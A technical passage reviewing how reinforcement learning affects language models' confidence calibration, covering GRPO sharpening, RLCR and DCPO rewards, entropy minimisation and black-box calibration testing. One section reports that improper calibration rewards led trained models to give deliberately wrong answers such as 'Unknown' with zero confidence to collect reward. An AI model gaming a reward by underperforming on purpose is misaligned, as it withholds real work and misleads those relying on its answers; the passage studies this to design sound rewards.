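where p_k is the response's probability and r_k its reward. Take two right responses with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one with 0.2, so that J is 0.8. The rates are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The wrong response loses ground, but the more common right response also gains on the other one, although both earn the same reward.

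Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same expected reward. Their experiment does show probability becoming more concentrated. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, its average confidence on AIME 2024, a competition exam, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but a product of 0.88 over a 1,000-token solution would need a typical token probability of about 0.9999. The figures are more likely to be averages per token.

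The results are less clear on whether overconfidence grew. Across five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues point instead to positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but by their definition it is part of ECE and can't be larger, so they must have calculated it some other way. AUROC is easier to interpret, and its fall from 0.796 to 0.749 means the model's probabilities were worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones after training.

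A peaked distribution also makes alternative answers less likely to appear. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three different answers in one response, with a point for each correct answer. On programming tasks, three separate responses from a conventionally trained model contained 2.1 distinct programs on average, and the new training raised this to 3.0. The first program in the list was correct 49% of the time, compared with 29% for a single response from the conventional model. On medical diagnosis, the lists contained more of the plausible conditions, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%.

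### Calibration rewards

Another approach pays the model for the confidence it states. In a method called RLCR, a model that states confidence q earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

which is the right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as p² − (p − q)². For any p, stating q = p is best, and the reward is then p², which grows with p. The model therefore gains from answering as well as it can.

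Small changes to the RLCR formula can remove the incentive to answer correctly. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that to preserve it, the reward must be proper, and its expected value under honestly stated confidence must never fall as p, the probability of a correct answer, rises. With the Brier score alone, the expected value is −p(1 − p), so a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets the same reward as an answer certain to be correct. With the right-or-wrong reward minus twice the Brier score, it is p(2p − 1), so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever p is below one half. If log loss replaces the Brier score in the RLCR formula, an attempt breaks even at p = 0.65.

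They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with each scheme. One dataset consisted of questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus the Brier score (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
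| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, doubling the Brier score did proportionally the most damage on hard questions. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the score did not reduce accuracy on one maths dataset, but reduced it to zero on a harder one.

A safe scheme can still punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. One such scheme comes from a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, as in the earlier example of acting on a prediction. Averaging over all values of t gives a model with stated confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This reward and RLCR's both produced well-calibrated models on a maths dataset, while the right-or-wrong reward,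 which ignores stated confidence, left the most overconfidence.

In these experiments RLCR's reward cost at most about two percentage points of accuracy. Ma and colleagues found a larger cost and argue that it is built in. Right responses tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. If a model is overconfident, a calibration reward pushes its mean confidence down, and giving fewer of the confident responses achieves this, at the price of giving fewer right ones. In their formal version, the inner product of the gradient for accuracy and the gradient for calibration is

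−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

where ℓ is the calibration loss and c the mean confidence. For an overconfident model ∂ℓ/∂c is positive, so the product is negative and the two gradients conflict.

But the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, even though raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the loss is the squared gap, including that effect makes the inner product zero or positive, so the conflict is less fundamental than the paper suggests.

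Their remedy, DCPO, works well all the same. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The tokens of the answer learn only from the right-or-wrong reward. The tokens of the confidence learn only from its distance to a target, which mixes the share of right responses in the group with whether this particular response was right. These are averages over the five maths benchmarks:

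| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

When Ma and colleagues applied both rewards to all the tokens, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This result is better evidence for separating the rewards than the proof is. Tan, Lin and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper, because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and its target. If 60% of the responses in a group are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right responses from wrong ones then gets the highest expected reward by stating 0.8 rather than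 0.6.

A good reward may also have little effect on confidence values that the model rarely writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three reasoning models for their confidence before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a value below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model writes. The rate p_k (r_k − J) applies to confidence values too, so a value that appears once in a thousand responses gets almost no reinforcement, however well it would score. RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B but did not improve its AUROC. Between an easier and a harder maths benchmark, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%. All five calibration methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tried worked better when they first fine-tuned the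 model on examples spread evenly across the whole range of confidence values.

The right target also depends on when the model states its confidence. Before any reasoning, the best available target is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. After reasoning, the working may show whether this particular attempt went well. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence at both points, with a separate target for each. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut ECE on maths problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that uses a single confidence number.

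In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) fix the model's answers before training its confidence, so that training doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes. They measure how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, use labelled examples to convert this to a probability of error, and use that probability as the training target. On factual questions, their method reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 42.0% to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a Brier reward. The Brier reward gave a slightly better AUROC, 0.834 against 0.815. On school maths problems, which neither model had trained on, the ECE was 3.2% with their method and 33.3% with the Brier reward.

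### Raising scores by lowering entropy

Several papers in 2025 improved reasoning without labels by making the outputs more peaked. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* used low entropy as the only reward, and scores on maths and science questions rose across model families and sizes. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) used a single unlabelled problem. According to *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025), ten steps of that training brought larger gains than reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. The same paper describes work by Agarwal and colleagues, who lowered entropy while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was answering, without changing its weights. The model matched or beat GPT-4o on a scientific programming benchmark.

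Part of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. Qwen's specialised maths models gained the most, but they started near zero on some benchmarks because they often failed to follow the instructions. Fine-tuning on labelled data has a similar effect. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on Arabic reading questions. Its accuracy in six other languages rose from 45.3% to 78.8% as its probabilities became more peaked on the right options. Languages related to Arabic had no consistent advantage (Hebrew gained 44 points, Amharic 22 and French 33), so the model probably learned the task's format.

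The rest fits an explanation known as sharpening, in which training moves probability towards answers that the model already favours. Suppose a model faces two kinds of question. On the first kind, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong ones 20% each. On the second, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and two wrong ones 50% and 20%. Sharpening here means cubing these shares and rescaling them to add up to one, and full sharpening gives the most common answer every time:

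| Questions whose most common answer is right | Measure | Original | Cubed | Fully sharpened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | accuracy of one response | 38% | 62% | 80% |
| 80% | mean confidence | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 20% | accuracy of one response | 32% | 28% | 20% |
| 20% | mean confidence | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1 |

In the first two rows, sharpening more than doubles accuracy without adding any information to the model. The most common answer is right for 80% of these questions, so the original confidence of 0.42 is much too low. Cubing the probabilities brings it close to 80%, while full sharpening makes it too high. In the last two rows, the model was already overconfident, and sharpening makes both its accuracy and its calibration worse.

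Nakkiran and colleagues found a real example similar to the first case. When pre-trained models reasoned step by step about school maths problems, the most common of 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%. Sharpening should help there, and so would taking the most common of several answers, without changing the model. The overconfident post-trained models they studied are more like the second case.

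The papers on entropy minimisation mainly track accuracy, which can't show whether confidence rose too far. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* identifies overconfidence as a possible problem and tests more models and datasets in response. It also finds that confidence in the last few tokens of a response follows accuracy most closely, probably because those tokens contain the answer.

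Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most common answer. Suppose a model begins its response with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Token A leads to three different answers equally often, and token B always leads to a fourth. The fourth answer is the most common, at 40% against 20% for each of the others, but a model that always picks the most probable token will start with A and never give that answer.

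Without labels, training has no way to correct a model that favours a wrong answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that are all wrong, because they all receive the same reward. An entropy reward would reinforce the wrong answer, and if training continues for long enough the model can collapse onto it, as image classifiers can when they minimise entropy during use. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, similarly summarise the evidence as showing that lower entropy can improve accuracy, but that this depends heavily on how capable the model was to begin with.

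Their own experiments, with several copies of a model working together, show that comparing entropy between models can mislead. Within each family, the group was more often wrong on questions where the single model had higher entropy. Yet the Qwen models were more accurate than the Llama models, even though their total entropy was 100 to 1,000 per question and Llama's was less than 100. Qwen tended to check and revise its answers, while Llama often repeated answers without checking them.

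### Entropy bonuses and exploration

Many engineers reward high entropy during reinforcement learning. The bonus has the same form as the confidence penalty for classifiers, but its purpose is to keep the model trying different solutions. If a correct solution has a probability of 1%, a group of eight responses contains it about 8% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to 0.8%. Once all the responses in a group are alike, they earn the same reward and training stops making progress. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

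The bonus doesn't calibrate the model. If its weight is λ and each answer k has an expected reward r_k, the best probabilities are proportional to e^(r_k / λ). In a question with two possible answers, of which the first is right with probability q, the best probability for the first answer is:

| q | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.9997 | 0.83 |

With λ = 0.5, the first row happens to be right and the second is too low. With λ = 0.1, both are too high. A bonus can make probability concentrate more slowly and leave more alternatives to sample from, but someone still has to check the resulting confidence against labelled answers.

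### Judging a model when its probabilities are hidden

Many commercial services return only text. A user can still test how far to trust the answers:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the real task. Set aside one part for fitting and another for the final test.
2. Ask each question 10 to 50 times in separate conversations, with the randomness setting left at its normal value. Group the answers by meaning, and record the most common answer and its share.
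3. In a separate run, ask for an answer followed by the probability that it is right. Keep this score apart from the first one.
4. On the fitting questions, turn each score into a probability with Platt scaling, or with isotonic regression if there are many examples.
5. On the test questions, compare the two scores by Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE. Do this separately for each important type of question, and read the most confident errors.
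6. Choose a threshold below which a person checks the answer or the system declines. Repeat the whole test whenever the provider changes the model.

A temperature is a risky choice in step 4. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to state its confidence while rating the emotional tone of texts, then corrected the numbers using 1,000 labelled examples:

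| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.624 | 0.527 |
| Temperature | 0.351 | 0.251 |
| Platt scaling | 0.005 | 0.130 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.011 | 0.133 |

When the only options are "right" and "wrong", temperature scaling can move a stated confidence towards 0.5 but never past it. From the figures, the model seems to have been right only about 15% of the time, so temperature scaling moved its confidences to about 0.5 and could not lower them further. Platt scaling also fits an offset, which let it lower them below 0.5.

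After Platt scaling, the model's stated confidence had a very small ECE but gave almost no help in identifying the correct answers. Assigning 0.15 to every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.13, the same as the corrected model's. The correction had much the same effect as mean replacement has on image classifiers.
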